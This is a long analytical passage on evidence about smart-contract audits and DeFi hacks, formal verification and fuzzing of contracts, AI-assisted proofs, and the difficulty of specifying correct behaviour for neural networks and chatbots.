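Landsman and colleagues report that top-tier audits are associated with fewer hacks. They count an auditor as top-tier if it ranked among the three largest by market share over the previous six months. The six firms they name are CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist. OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits and Certora, which all examined Balancer, are not among them. Market share is a doubtful measure of quality, since firms can win it by selling many quick reviews. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace*, a study in *Management Science*, finds that auditors build their reputations partly through advertising.

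The evidence for a top-tier benefit also depends on the method. Two of the three designs show a benefit. The third, the Heckman correction, estimates each protocol's chance of buying any audit and uses that estimate to adjust the comparison among audited protocols. It shows no significant difference between top-tier auditors and the rest.

One of these uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers reasoned that teams with a public code repository could now check more of their own work and would need an expensive auditor less. These teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. They also suffered more hacks than expected (the negative estimate in the table), which the researchers attribute to the missing audits.

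That explanation holds only if ChatGPT had no other effect on hacks at these protocols, which is hard to believe. If programmers used it to find flaws, attackers could use it on the same public code. In the study's test, even the older model GPT-3.5 flagged 62.5 per cent of known flaws in sample contracts. More capable attackers would produce the same pattern as missing audits. Better checking by programmers would instead hide some of the benefit of a top-tier audit, so the net bias is unknown.

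The study then uses the same instrument for bug bounties. Teams with public repositories became more likely to offer one after ChatGPT's release, and the study estimates that a bounty programme reduces hacks. But if ChatGPT changed both the choice of auditor and the use of bounties, and both affect hacks, then neither analysis has isolated a single cause. The bounty estimate also seems too large. It is a fall of 28 percentage points in the chance of a hack within six months, when only about 4 per cent of protocols suffer one in their first six months. A simpler comparison of the same protocol with and without a bounty programme gives a more believable fall of 1.7 points, but teams may start a programme at the same time as they make other security improvements.

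The remaining design relies on differences between blockchains. Protocols hired fewer top-tier auditors if they were on blockchains where token-holder voting was common before ChatGPT's release, perhaps because the community reviewed more of the code. Top-tier audits again appear to reduce hacks, and the instrument is stronger. But this test covers only 192 protocols, of which about eight would have been hacked at the full sample's rate. Blockchains also differ in their programming languages, users and attackers, any of which could affect hacks directly.

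The text also overstates one result. It says top-tier audits significantly reduced both the likelihood of a hack and the loss in the main ChatGPT analysis, but the table shows a significant result only for likelihood. The estimate for losses is −5.488, with a standard error of 5.145.

Lyandres (2024) has posted online a more cautious abstract of the study, *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*. It calls the evidence "descriptive" and repeats that having an audit at launch has no significant association with later breaches or losses. It omits the claim that top-tier audits reduce breaches but still says that top-tier and bounty-based auditing support trust in DeFi. Lyandres lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*.

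The evidence that an audit of unspecified quality does not reliably protect a contract is therefore stronger than the evidence that a top-tier audit or a bounty programme does. These studies do not show that audits are useless, because they cannot count the thefts that audits prevented. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute for that count. Beyer cites work by Perez and Livshits on 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable, of which attackers had exploited fewer than 2 per cent.

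### When hacks happen and what they cost the auditor

Nearly 80 per cent of the hacks in the study by Landsman and colleagues came within six months of launch, many of them in the first three. The pattern holds for both audited and unaudited protocols. It is partly due to the period covered, since the hack records end in June 2025 and the newest protocols had only about five months in which a later hack could be recorded. Still, it suggests that protocols are most at risk just after an audit, because that is when attackers can first attack the live code. A team could limit the damage by capping deposits for the first few months.

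When attackers hack an auditor's client, the auditor's market share falls by about 4.2 percentage points within three months, roughly a fifth of the average share among the six large firms. There is no significant loss after six and twelve months. The measure counts any hack of an audited client, whether or not the auditor missed anything, so it can't show that auditors lose market share for bad work in particular.

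How much business an auditor loses after a hack may depend little on whether it was at fault. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited the bridge Poly Network before hackers stole more than $600 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a technical explanation within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35 to 25 per cent, then recovered. Hacken communicated mainly in private, and its share fell from between 15 and 20 per cent to below 5 per cent. Landsman and colleagues attribute the difference to how the firms handled the crisis, although a single case can't rule out other causes.

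After being hacked, protocols that had used a smaller auditor, or none, became more likely to hire a top-tier firm. If market share is a poor guide to quality, hacks could send more business to the largest firms without improving the audits.

### Which attacks have receded

Some of the best-known types of attack on DeFi now cause much smaller losses. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* covers 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025 and excludes thefts from conventional exchanges such as Bybit. Total losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. The median loss per incident fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025.

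Flash-loan attacks caused 54 per cent of losses in 2020 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. Bridge incidents fell from 73 per cent of losses in 2022 to 3 per cent in 2025, or from about $1.9 billion to $20 million. Flaws in the logic of individual protocols, such as Balancer's rounding error, made up 89 per cent of losses in 2025.

Halborn's figure seems to contradict Immunefi's because the two measure different things. Halborn reports that flash loans featured in 83.3 per cent of "eligible" exploits in 2024, meaning attacks in which a flash loan was possible, while Immunefi's figure is a share of all the money lost. The figures also depend on how each firm classifies incidents, since a flash loan can be a tool in an attack with a different underlying cause.

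Immunefi, which sells bug-bounty services, credits audits and bounties for part of the improvement. It also credits better shared code, such as standard guards against re-entrancy. These guards set a lock when a function starts and release it when the function ends, so a second call in between fails. Once a public library has a reliable version, every project can use it, audited or not. Newer oracles often report a price averaged over time, which flash loans affect much less because they distort the price for only one transaction.

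The audit findings that Beyer collected offer a rough way to separate these explanations. Re-entrancy fell from about 6 per cent of findings in 2022 to about 3 per cent in 2025, which suggests that fewer of these flaws were reaching auditors. If programmers had kept making the same mistakes and auditors had only caught more of them, the flaws should have remained common in audit reports. Shared guards are a likely reason for the decline, though programmers may also have learned from earlier audits or used automated tools before the review.

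Price manipulation rose instead, from about 2 per cent of findings to between 6 and 7 per cent. Because the total number of published findings also grew, the yearly count rose from roughly 50 to more than 400. Auditors were evidently still finding many unsafe uses of prices while losses from flash loans fell, so they may deserve more of the credit in this case. These counts are only suggestive, because more firms published reports in the later years and the findings do not show which flaws an attacker could have used.

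Neither explanation fits bridges very well. Many of the designs that failed in 2022 relied on a small group of key holders, and Immunefi says projects have since retired or strengthened most of them. But Kelp DAO's bridge had a similar weakness because it trusted a single verifier. At the time of the Kelp DAO theft, 47 per cent of applications on the same messaging system had a similar setup. Kelp DAO and Drift together lost almost as much in April 2026 as Immunefi counted for all of 2025, so the decline may not last.

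### What a study of AI assessments would need

To test whether assessments make AI systems safer, researchers would first need a list of releases, including those that caused no known harm. A smart contract has a launch date and an address, but an AI developer may offer one model through several products and change each of them every few weeks. Researchers would therefore have to decide which changes count as a new release.

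A study of whether assessing AI models before release reduces serious incidents would need a large sample. If 4 per cent of unassessed releases led to a serious incident and assessment halved that rate, the study would need about 1,100 assessed releases and 1,100 unassessed ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The leading developers release far fewer major models than that. Including smaller open-weight models would enlarge the sample, but most of them pose different risks.

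Researchers would also have to agree on what an incident is. A theft from a contract leaves a public record with a date and an amount. Harm from an AI system may be a fraud, a dangerous instruction or an agent's break-in at another company, and the model's part in it may be hard to establish. A developer that monitors its system closely will find more incidents than one that does not. If the same developer also pays for better assessments, those assessments will seem to increase incidents. A study could reduce this problem by counting only harms that outsiders can confirm, but it would miss many others.

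The assessments must differ in quality, and researchers must be able to measure the difference without using market share as a proxy. They could record how many days the assessors had, what access they got and whether they tested the finished product or only the bare model. Selection would remain a problem, since developers have the most reason to assess their most capable and dangerous models. A law that required assessment only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would help. Models just above and just below the threshold should be similar in other respects, so comparing their incident rates would give better evidence than comparing all assessed and unassessed models, provided that developers did not adjust their training to stay under the threshold. It is unclear whether anyone has attempted such a study.

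## How a property of a contract is proved

Successful formal verification shows that a stated property of a single contract holds for every input and every order of transactions, under stated assumptions. The audit statistics, by contrast, describe thousands of protocols together and cannot establish that any one of them is safe.

### Why contracts suit proof

Programmers usually write contracts in a language such as Solidity or Vyper. A compiler translates the source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and the blockchain stores only the bytecode. Every validating computer runs it by the same rules, called the Ethereum virtual machine (EVM).

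A proof about a program requires the program's execution semantics, the rules that fix what each step of a computation does. *KEVM* (Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues, 2018) gives these rules for the whole EVM in a form that a computer can both run and use in proofs. It describes the machine's state as more than 70 fields, including the instruction that runs next, a stack of numbers for intermediate results and the permanent storage of each account. Each instruction is a rule for changing some of these fields. The rule for subtraction, for example, takes two numbers off the stack and puts their difference back.

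The EVM had only 65 distinct instructions at the time, and the definition fits in fewer than 3,000 lines. Because the definition can run programs, its creators could test it like any other version of the EVM, and it passed Ethereum's official test suites. They also found inconsistencies in the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's semi-formal specification.

Hildenbrandt and colleagues call contracts ideal targets for verification because they are "small, terminating, deterministic programs". The EVM's arithmetic rules are also exact, though odd, so a prover can model them without guesswork. The EVM uses whole numbers from 0 to 2<sup>256</sup> − 1, and results above the maximum wrap around, starting again from zero. Division by zero gives zero.

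Programs terminate because each instruction uses up some gas, the unit in which users pay for computation. If a transaction runs out of gas, it stops and the EVM reverses everything it did except the fee, so a proof doesn't have to cover half-completed transactions. But when one contract calls another, the inner call can fail while the outer one continues, so the proof has to cover both outcomes.

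A prover covers every input at once by running the code on symbols instead of particular numbers. Suppose a token contract lets a sender with balance *a* transfer an amount *x* to someone with balance *b*. The code first checks whether *a* is at least *x*, so the prover follows both paths. If the check passes, the balances become *a* − *x* and *b* + *x*, which should still add up to *a* + *b*. If it fails, nothing changes. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, then looks for numbers that would make the sum change. It will find some here, because *b* + *x* could exceed the largest allowed number and wrap round. To exclude that case, someone has to prove that the total supply of tokens is always small enough to prevent it.

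Tests with symbolic values can catch errors that ordinary tests miss. In a token called HackerGold, the programmer typed `=+` instead of `+=`, so a payment replaced the recipient's balance instead of adding to it. Someone with no tokens who received 10 correctly ended up with 10, but someone with 50 also ended up with 10 instead of 60. The tests missed the error because they checked a first payment, when the balance was zero, and human auditors had declared the token secure. A test with a symbolic starting balance would have covered 50 as well as zero.

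### Invariants and induction

A protocol may process millions of transactions in any order, and no tool can check every possible history. To prove an invariant, verifiers use induction, which has two parts:

1. **Base case.** The property holds immediately after the contract's creation.
2. **Inductive step.** For each function, if the property holds before a call, it also holds afterwards, whatever the arguments.

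If both parts succeed, the property holds at creation, so it holds after the first transaction, then after the second, and so on. A failed call changes nothing, so it cannot break the property. A contract with 20 functions needs 21 proofs, one for creation and one for each function, however many transactions it processes.

The inductive step can fail even when the property is true. Suppose a contract stores a number that starts at 0, and its only function adds 2. The number will never be 7. But a prover that assumes only "the number is not 7" must also check a starting value of 5, and adding 2 to that gives 7. The contract can never reach 5, but this doesn't follow from the property alone. The remedy is to prove a stronger property, in this case that the number is always even. When a prover reports a violation, engineers therefore have to work out whether the contract could ever reach the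 state where the violation starts.

### The Fundamental Equation of DAI

DAI is a stablecoin, a token intended to stay worth one dollar. Users lock collateral in a vault to borrow newly created DAI, and they owe fees on the loan. In May 2022, about $10 billion of collateral backed about $6.5 billion of DAI. Barry and Kirstein's *When Invariants Aren't* describes how MakerDAO, the organisation behind DAI, used a tool from the verification firm Certora to check the system's best-known property.

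The property is a matter of bookkeeping. All DAI comes from debt, so the total amount of DAI should equal the total amount owed. The Vat, the contract that keeps DAI's central accounts, would express this as:

debt = vice + sum over every collateral type *i* of (Art<sub>*i*</sub> × rate<sub>*i*</sub>)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| debt | All the DAI in existence |
| vice | Debt that no vault backs, for which the protocol itself is responsible |
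| Art<sub>*i*</sub> | Total "normalised" debt of all vaults with collateral type *i*, before fees |
| rate<sub>*i*</sub> | The multiplier that adds the accumulated fees for that type |

The Vat splits vault debt into Art and rate so that it can change a single multiplier, rate, when fees accrue. Updating every vault each time would take too much computation. With a fee of 5 per cent a year, the rate after two years is 1.05<sup>2</sup>, or 1.1025. Someone who then draws 110.25 DAI adds 110.25 ÷ 1.1025, or 100, to Art.

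Readers can follow the inductive step in the source code, a copy of which is on Hackage, a library of Haskell software. The function `heal` cancels unbacked debt against DAI, subtracting the same amount from debt and vice. When the protocol seizes a vault, the vault's debt leaves Art and the same value is added to vice. The function `fold` changes a rate. If the rate rises by *r*, vault debt rises by Art × *r*, and `fold` creates that much new DAI. In each case, the two sides of the equation stay equal.

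The function `init`, which sets up a new type of collateral, is the exception. It first checks that the type's rate is zero, as a test that nobody has set the type up before. It then sets the rate to one, which the contract stores as 10<sup>27</sup> because it has only whole numbers. Certora's prover found a counterexample in which this breaks the equation. Debt, vice and the rate of one collateral type were all zero, but that type's Art was not. The call changed the type's contribution to the sum from Art × 0 to Art × 1 but created no DAI to match it.

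The prover had assumed only that the equation held beforehand, so this starting state might have been unreachable, like the 5 in the invented contract. MakerDAO's engineers quickly saw a way to reach it. Sky's *Vat (Core Accounting)* explains that `fold` takes a signed number, so it can lower a rate as well as raise it. It can return the rate to zero while vaults still have normalised debt. The following figures are invented and use a single collateral type.

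| Step | debt | vice | Art | rate | vice + Art × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 10 | 100 | 1.10 | 120 |
| `heal` cancels 4 | 116 | 6 | 100 | 1.10 | 116 |
| `fold` raises the rate by 0.02 | 118 | 6 | 100 | 1.12 | 118 |
| `fold` lowers the rate by 1.12 | 6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| `init` sets the rate to 1 | 6 | 6 | 100 | 1 | **106** |

The equation still holds after both calls to `fold`, including the one that reduces the vaults' debt to zero and removes 112 DAI. It fails only when `init` restores 100 of that debt without restoring the matching DAI.

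People had known the equation since at least 2018 and believed it could be proved mathematically. The belief was reasonable because the functions that ordinary users call keep the two sides equal, and fees normally raise a rate from one rather than lower it to zero. The project had also used formal verification early on. DappHub's *k-dss*, an earlier verification of the same system using KEVM, specified each function separately. For `heal`, it listed the four stored values that should fall and the conditions under which the call should succeed. A similar specification for `init` would require it to change the rate from zero to one, which it does. Verifying the functions one by one can therefore succeed even when a relationship between the totals is false.

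No funds were at risk, because only the MKR token holders who govern MakerDAO, and contracts they trusted, could call `fold` and `init`. The sequence would have left vault owners owing more DAI than existed, which could have pushed DAI's price above a dollar and made loans hard to repay. But governance could already do much worse, so the protocol delays governance actions to give users time to withdraw, and a minority of MKR holders can trigger a shutdown. Barry and Kirstein planned a fix for future versions on other blockchains.

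### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. The later attack on Balancer, for example, broke none of the central rules in Certora's 2022 proofs. Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) describes a more ambitious specification for Suilend, a lending protocol on the Sui blockchain. One obvious property is that a liquidation moves the right tokens to the right accounts. Certora also required a liquidation to lower the borrower's loan-to-value ratio (debt divided by collateral).

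Suilend's code did not always meet that requirement. Suppose a borrower owes $97 against collateral worth $100, and liquidators earn a 5 per cent bonus. A liquidator repays $40 and collects $42 of collateral, leaving a debt of $57 against $58. The ratio of debt to collateral has risen from 97 to 98.3 per cent, and another liquidation would raise it further. Liquidation raises the ratio whenever it exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + bonus), which is about 95.2 per cent here. The code transferred every token correctly, so a proof of the obvious property would have passed. Certora writes that most of the work is choosing what to prove. Suilend fixed the problem by capping the bonus according to the current ratio.

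Facts outside the code enter a proof as assumptions. Certora proved that a healthy Suilend position stays healthy after any user operation if prices and interest have not moved, so the proof gives no protection against a false price from an oracle. Similarly, a prover can establish that only an administrator can change a setting, but not whether the person using the administrator's key has stolen it.

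A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. The Vyper language has a built-in lock against re-entrancy, the flaw exploited in the attack on The DAO. Functions labelled with the same key share a lock. While one of them waits for an outside contract to reply, the others should not be able to run.

A post-mortem by Vyper's developers explains how the compiler broke this promise. Version 0.2.14 sometimes stored a lock in the same place as other data. A user noticed when tests of the investment protocol Yearn failed, and the developers withdrew the release. Version 0.2.15, published in July 2021, fixed the overlap but dropped a line that reused one storage place for all functions with the same key, so each function got its own lock. An attacker could now pause one function and enter another, which checked a different lock and ran with out-of-date balances.

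Two more releases had the same error because the developers had no test that entered one function from another. They fixed it in version 0.3.1, four months after introducing it, but in the note on the first part of the fix they called it "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". Nobody warned the projects whose contracts were already running. On 30 July 2023 attackers exploited several pools on the exchange Curve. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimates that they took $70 million and that rescues by friendly hackers reduced the loss to about $52 million.

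A proof about the Vyper source code could have assumed that the locks worked as intended. A proof about the bytecode would have dealt with the separate locks the compiler actually produced, and could have exposed the problem if someone had specified that no two functions with the same key may overlap. Hildenbrandt and colleagues recommend verifying bytecode for this reason, and they mention another compiler bug that forced a project to reissue a token that held and processed $190 million. Specifications for bytecode are more awkward to write, since it has no functions or data types. Leip (2026) gives the same reason for verifying the compiled form of ordinary programs in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

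Auditors rarely manage to connect every layer from specification to running code. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that clients often lack a full specification and keep changing their code, and that most of the compilers involved are unverified. The firm therefore uses formal methods mainly to find flaws and guide its manual review, and warns that presenting these methods as high assurance can create false confidence.

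The theorem itself can also be wrong. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced the verification of 62 instructions in SP1 Hypercube, a system that runs programs and produces short cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete, correct proofs for 51. Three instructions had no theorem. One theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so a proof checker accepts any conclusion drawn from it. Four other theorems compared an instruction that reads two or four bytes of memory with the rule for reading one byte, and their proofs were also unfinished.

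Gunton's review had started with a bug in a jump instruction, which made SP1 fail an ordinary compliance test. The instruction should clear the last binary digit of its destination address, but SP1 did not. The theorem did not apply to the affected inputs because it assumed that the uncleared address was already a multiple of four. The bug could crash SP1 on valid programs but did not let anyone forge a result, and Succinct fixed it after Gunton's team reported it.

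### Fuzzing against proof

If an ordinary test can find what a proof missed, a project with a limited budget might do better to spend it on testing. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* argues for roughly that. The firm gives four reasons why proofs of whole systems often fall short:

- Verifiers may have to rewrite the code to suit the tool, and so prove something about a near copy. An earlier verification of Ethereum's deposit contract first did this with pseudocode.
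- They may replace complicated functions with summaries, which then have to be right.
- Loops may need an artificial limit on the number of repetitions.
- The solver may run out of time, particularly when the code multiplies many unknown quantities, and then it guarantees nothing.

Trail of Bits then tried to find two well-known bugs that formal verification had discovered, using its fuzzer, Echidna. The firm wrote the DAI equation as a short test function and had Echidna call the Vat's functions in random sequences. In less than a minute on an ordinary computer, Echidna found a sequence that broke the equation. The other bug was in the lending protocol Compound, which recorded the kinds of collateral a user held as 16 binary digits. Part of the code read only eight of them, so it could ignore some of a user's collateral and allow the liquidation of a fully backed loan. Echidna found this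 bug within minutes.

These results are impressive, but Trail of Bits already knew that both properties were false and roughly where they failed. Certora and MakerDAO had done the harder job of stating the properties. The two bugs were also chosen because verifiers had found and publicised them, so they cannot show how many bugs a fuzzer would miss. Trail of Bits, which was promoting a service that writes invariants for clients, does accept that stating the property is important, and says that writing good invariants is 80 per cent of the work.

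Barry and Kirstein, on the other side of the debate, value formal verification because it checks all execution paths, including rare ones. Suppose a contract misbehaves for a single value of a 64-bit number. A fuzzer testing a million different values a second would need almost 600,000 years to try every one. Good fuzzers do better by copying constants from the code and favouring inputs that reach new parts of it, but they can't guarantee finding the value. A solver can often work it out directly from the condition in the code.

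The two methods also err in opposite directions. When a fuzzer reports a violation, it gives a sequence of calls that someone can replay, but it may miss violations if it doesn't run for long enough. Certora's prover can report violations that could never happen, which the DAI engineers had to check for, but it should never pass a false property unless the prover itself has a bug. Fuzzing is more useful for finding mistakes in code that changes every week. Once the code is stable, a proof can show that a property always holds, which more fuzzing could not.

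Trail of Bits also wrote that it had trouble finding public bugs that only formal verification had discovered. More recent work on ordinary software has weakened that point. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing programme. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points where fuzzers feed in data, and they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

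The property in those proofs was that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Nearly every program should meet that requirement, so nobody has to write a new one for each library. But a lending pool can give away all its money without crashing, so its designers have to define what counts as giving it away.

### Invariants written after the theft

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, asked whether the right invariants would have stopped real thefts. They checked the invariants at runtime instead of proving them. The contract tests each invariant during every transaction and reverses the transaction if the invariant is false. This needs no proof that the rest of the code is correct, but it costs gas, and a badly chosen invariant will block honest users.

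One of their cases is BeautyChain (BEC), a token that attackers exploited in April 2018. A function paid the same amount to several recipients after checking that the sender had enough tokens to cover the total. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2<sup>255</sup>. The total, 2 × 2<sup>255</sup> = 2<sup>256</sup>, wraps round to zero, so even a sender with no tokens would pass the check. The researchers' invariant limits the amount to the largest allowed number divided by the number of recipients.

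The researchers' 28 invariants stopped all 28 attacks. For each attack, the researchers added the check to a version of the contract, then replayed both the original malicious transaction and a public reconstruction of the attack against it. Every replay failed at the expected step.

That perfect score follows from how they chose the cases, and they call it "a consequence of our ground truth protocol". They started from a public collection of 871 reconstructed attacks, of which 359 were on Ethereum. For each case, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours writing an invariant, using the attack and any published analysis. They added an invariant to the dataset only if it worked. In another 25 cases they failed to write one, citing their limited knowledge of the protocols and the time limit. If those were all the attacks they attempted, they succeeded in 28 of 53, or 53 per cent.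 They do not explain how they narrowed down the 359.

The cases also matter less than their combined loss of $1.07 billion suggests. Integer overflows in two similar tokens, BEC and SmartMesh, caused about $1.04 billion of that loss, and newer versions of Solidity block such overflows by default. At least 16 of the 28 attacks took less than $100,000.

To see whether the checks would have disrupted normal use, the researchers replayed 108,637 earlier transactions that had called the modified functions. The outcome stayed the same in 106,815 of them (98.3 per cent). Two tokens, BEC and grok, accounted for 93 per cent of these transactions, and their checks hardly ever changed the outcome. When those two tokens are excluded, the outcome stayed the same in 80 per cent of transactions.

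Some of the blocked transactions were earlier attacks, or uses the protocol's designers had never meant to allow, so blocking them was right. But nearly two-thirds came from contracts where the researchers judged their own check too strict. For Yearn's DAI vault, the check allowed only governance to call a certain function. It blocked 88 of 93 past calls, and all 88 came from an automated account that did routine maintenance.

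Hindsight therefore helped the researchers, who knew which function the attacker would use and what the attack looked like. Before launch, a developer has to guard every function against attacks nobody has thought of yet, without blocking legitimate users whose habits are still unknown. The study supports the claim that a short check can often express the missing requirement, but it does not show that developers would have written that check in time.

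The researchers also tried three automated tools that propose invariants. InvCon and InvCon+ look for patterns in a contract's past transactions, and FLAMES uses a language model trained on conditions from existing contracts. FLAMES proposed invariants for all 28 vulnerable functions and matched the researchers' invariant in two. The other tools matched none. This scoring may be too harsh, since a differently worded condition might also have stopped the attack. The researchers did not test the leading general-purpose AI models. Tools that learn from past transactions also have no data to learn from when a contract is newly launched.

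### Proofs written with AI agents

In 2026 Trail of Bits itself produced formal proofs on a considerable scale. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes the firm's review of Miden, a virtual machine that, like SP1, produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Part of the review covered Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic routines written in an assembly language the reviewers had never seen. The language had almost no tools, and its code is hard to follow because each instruction takes its inputs from a stack without naming them.

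The reviewers had six months before the code was ready, and they used AI agents to build the tools they lacked. The agents wrote a code navigator, a program that translates the assembly into a more readable form, a tool that searches for suspicious patterns, and a formal model of how Miden executes instructions. The model serves the same purpose for Miden as KEVM does for Ethereum. It is written in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. The work in Lean produced 95 proofs of correctness covering a large part of the core library.

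The tools also uncovered serious flaws, including one in which the code accepted a value without checking it, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal from account holders. Dahlgren credits the tools as a whole with such findings, so the example does not show that the proofs caught a flaw the other methods would have missed.

Building a formal model now takes much less effort than it did. KEVM took two developers about two months of light work, and then four developers three months of heavy work, before anyone could use it to verify a large system. For Miden, AI agents built the formal model alongside several other tools. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for cryptographic code in Rust. Conventional tools translate the code into Lean, existing libraries supply the mathematical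 definitions, and AI provers complete the remaining proofs.

Nobody has to trust an AI to accept a proof it wrote, because Lean checks each step. People still have to check the statement being proved, the assumptions and the model of the machine. In SP1, the proof checker had accepted the theorem with contradictory assumptions, and nobody noticed until an AI agent was told to list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the official specification. Gunton recommends stating results as a few overall theorems, since readers struggle to work out from dozens of separate ones what has been proved about the whole system.

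## Why a trained model has exact arithmetic but no full specification

Proving something about a program requires two kinds of definition. Execution semantics define what each step of the program does, as KEVM does for Ethereum. A behavioural specification defines which results are acceptable, as the DAI equation does for one part of MakerDAO's accounts. The phrase "fully specified semantics" can refer to either, so it is easy to mistake where contracts and neural networks differ. A network's arithmetic is about as well defined as a contract's, but the network lacks a complete statement of correct behaviour and internal parts whose separate purposes are known.

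### What a network computes

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write the calculation for each layer of a simple network as:

z<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> σ(z<sub>i−1</sub>) + b<sub>i</sub>

Here z<sub>i−1</sub> is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W<sub>i</sub> is a table of weights and b<sub>i</sub> is a list of constants. The function σ replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

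A hypothetical network labels two-pixel images, where the left pixel has brightness *a* and the right pixel has brightness *b*, both between 0 and 1. The first layer computes *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and σ replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer outputs the two resulting numbers as scores for "left is brighter" and "right is brighter". If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, the scores are 0.4 and 0, so the label is "left is brighter".

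A large language model's layers are more complicated, but every step is still arithmetic. The procedure that picks words from the model's probabilities is also exactly defined, even when it picks at random. Machines may round decimals differently or add them in a different order, so a proof would have to allow for small numerical differences. The EVM avoids these differences by using whole numbers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, Ammann calls representing neural networks in a formal language "less a semantic challenge than a practical one".

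A bigger obstacle is that a network's weights have no known parts with assigned jobs. MakerDAO's `heal` function, by contrast, has one job, so engineers can state a requirement for it, check the function separately and use the result in a proof about the whole system.

Researchers have recovered the procedure a network learned in very simple cases. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what it had learned into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Everyone also already agrees on what addition is, and better tools would not supply that agreement for other tasks. If a tool recovered exactly how a chatbot answers someone in distress, the team would still need a statement of the right answer.

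### The three inputs to a proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It outputs yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no.

| Input | Lending pool | Image classifier | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Bytecode and the rules of the EVM | Layers and weights | Weights, instructions, filters, tools and sampling settings |
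| Environment | Any caller, any order of calls, any price the oracle may report | Every image the camera may supply | Everyone who may write to it, and what they do with the answers |
| Property | No user withdraws more than the pool owes them | The label matches what is in the picture | The answers are helpful, honest and harmless |

The first row can be completed in all three cases, although the chatbot's entry is long. The pool's environment is easy to describe because outsiders can reach the pool only through function calls. A verifier can therefore allow any caller to send anything in any order. Seshia and colleagues warn that the same approach may fail for a self-driving car. A model that allows too many movements in the street will include impossible ones, and the verifier will report so many false accidents that its results are useless.

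A chatbot resembles a contract in that a verifier could allow every possible text as input, but whether an answer is harmful depends on what happens after someone reads it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that a verifier without a model of the world can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs lead to.

Even for the classifier, the table describes the property only in English. Geng and colleagues observe that writing a proper specification of the inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly. For example, someone who could define, pixel by pixel, which images contain a pedestrian could use that definition to detect pedestrians instead of training a network.

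Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object without having to define "pedestrian". For a chatbot that can make purchases, a comparable rule might be that it never spends more than $100 without the user's approval, which ordinary code can check against payment records. A chatbot that only gives advice has no equivalent of distance or money to measure.

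### Four properties someone might want to prove

The property "never outputs this string" is easy to formalise as "for every prompt, the answer does not contain the string". It is probably false for a bare language model, because the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives any word a probability of exactly zero. Unless the software discards unlikely words, any string could appear eventually. A short filter that checks each answer before the user sees it can enforce the property. But if the string is the access code 7391, the filter will pass "seven three nine one". The specification is exact, but it doesn't capture the author's goal of keeping the code secret.

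Geng and colleagues give the standard formal version of "gives the same label under small changes to the image." If the network assigns label *i* to image *x*, then *i* must score higher than every other label on every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a chosen amount ε. In the two-pixel example, the property holds for ε = 0.1, because the pixels can get no closer than 0.5 and 0.3. It fails for ε = 0.2, because both pixels could then be 0.4 and the scores would tie.

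The difficulty here is defining "small". Cropping a photograph changes many pixels by a large amount, though a person would call the two images similar. Geng and colleagues raise the same problem for two sentences that differ by one synonym. The property also doesn't require the original label to be right, so a network that labels every image a cat would satisfy it.

Verifiers usually take their correct labels from a set of reference images, so their proofs cover only images very close to one of those. Geng and colleagues examined this limit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changing each pixel of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 was enough to make the network read it as an 8, while test images can differ from every training image by more than that. The regions around the training images covered none of the test images. The researchers instead recorded which neurons were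 active or inactive for most images of each digit, and used those patterns as the specification. The patterns covered up to 84 per cent of test images, but they come from the network itself, so they describe how it behaves, which may be wrong. One test image followed the verified pattern for a 1 although its official label was 7, which Geng and colleagues present as a sign that the labels can be imperfect too.

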